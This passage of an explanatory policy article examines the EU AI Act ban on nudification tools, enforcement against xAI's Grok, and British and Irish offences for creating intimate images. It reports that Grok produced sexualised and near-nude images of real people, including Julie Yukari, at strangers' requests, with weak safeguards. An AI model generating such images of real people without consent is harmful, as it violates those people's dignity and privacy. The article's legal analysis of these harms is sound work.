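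The ban on tools that make CSAM does not apply where national law allows the activity, for example for police work or for checking whether a system complies. This gives testers some protection, but in Ireland that protection depends partly on the 1998 Act, which has a narrow research defence.

On 2 December the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban and asked for comments by 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the Commission adopts a final version, companies will have to judge for themselves what "adequate" means.

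The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but the operators had known the date since July.

### Who enforces the ban against Grok

The Commission's AI Office, a different body from the AI Office of Ireland, has exclusive power over AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. It has the same power over systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the maker of the underlying model. This includes Grok's separate app, because xAI makes both the app and the model.

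So the ban covers pictures that users make privately in the app, which the Commission's DSA case probably does not cover. For Grok on X, the AI Office has to start from X's DSA risk reports, which had left Grok out.

The AI Office of Ireland would have little direct power over Grok. National authorities can ask the Commission's office to act, and it has four months to tell them whether it will. The Irish office may have a larger role in dealing with small nudification sites, many of which probably run on an unrelated company's model.

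### Britain's offence of creating an image

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in the summer of 2025, created an offence aimed at users, but it was not yet in force when the Grok images spread. The government brought it into force only after the controversy over Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains.

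The prosecution has to show that the person acted intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief that there was consent. It does not have to show that anyone shared the picture or suffered distress, as it would under Coco's Law. Since asking for the picture is enough, a user could probably be guilty even if the chatbot refused.

Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try the offence, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a comparison written for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026). Prosecutors must bring a case within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. In South Korea, by contrast, creating such images carries up to seven years in prison. Bailie describes the British offence as part of the law of England and Wales, although lawyers and ministers often call it a UK offence.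 By August the Scottish government had consulted on similar offences.

Britain has since passed a law against the tools as well. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a new offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification tools" and a duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

### What would have been different in January 2026

None of these measures can change the law for the images behind the 244 referrals, because Ireland's constitution forbids making an act criminal after someone has done it. If the measures had been in force before the surge, their effects would have been quite uneven.

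The EU ban would have changed xAI's position most. The company would have needed working safeguards before it offered Grok's image tools in Europe, and after the warning letter of August 2025 it would have struggled to argue that the abuse was unforeseeable. Spicy Mode would have needed a filter that reliably blocked images of real people, or some proof that those people had consented.

But xAI could have complied with the ban by blocking nudity and sexual activity while still allowing requests for bikinis and underwear, which produced most of the pictures that made Grok notorious. Strangers used Grok to make pictures of Julie Yukari nearly naked, and the ban might not have protected her at all. The DSA and the GDPR remain better legal means of dealing with such pictures.

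The Commission would also have needed time to prove a breach. Its DSA case was still open in December, so in the first two weeks of January the ban could only have worked as a deterrent.

An offence of creating intimate images would have mattered more to users than the EU ban. Under either the Labour or the Sinn Féin bill, a man who used Grok's app to make a nude picture of a colleague would have committed a crime even if he showed it to nobody. Users who made sexually explicit pictures of children could already be charged under the 1998 Act.

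If making the picture had been a crime in itself, gardaí who found private deepfakes of adults on a seized phone could have opened a case without first proving that the owner had shared them. They would usually still have had to find the woman in the picture and ask whether she had consented. There were fewer than ten AI cases about adults by March, so the change would have added little to their work at first, though more victims might have come forward.

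The offence proposed by the hotline would have been of almost no use in the Grok cases, because the users had not trained the model and did not possess it. It ran on xAI's computers.

None of the measures would have added staff to the ten-officer Online Child Exploitation Unit or got account records from the United States any sooner. However, a provider with abuse detection in place might have sent fuller reports to NCMEC. Since 2 December, the AI Act has also required generative systems that were on the EU market before August to put a machine-readable mark on their output. In January, when Willis could say only that gardaí believed the images came from AI, such marks could have helped to confirm it. A mark stored in a file's metadata would not have carried over to a screenshot, though.
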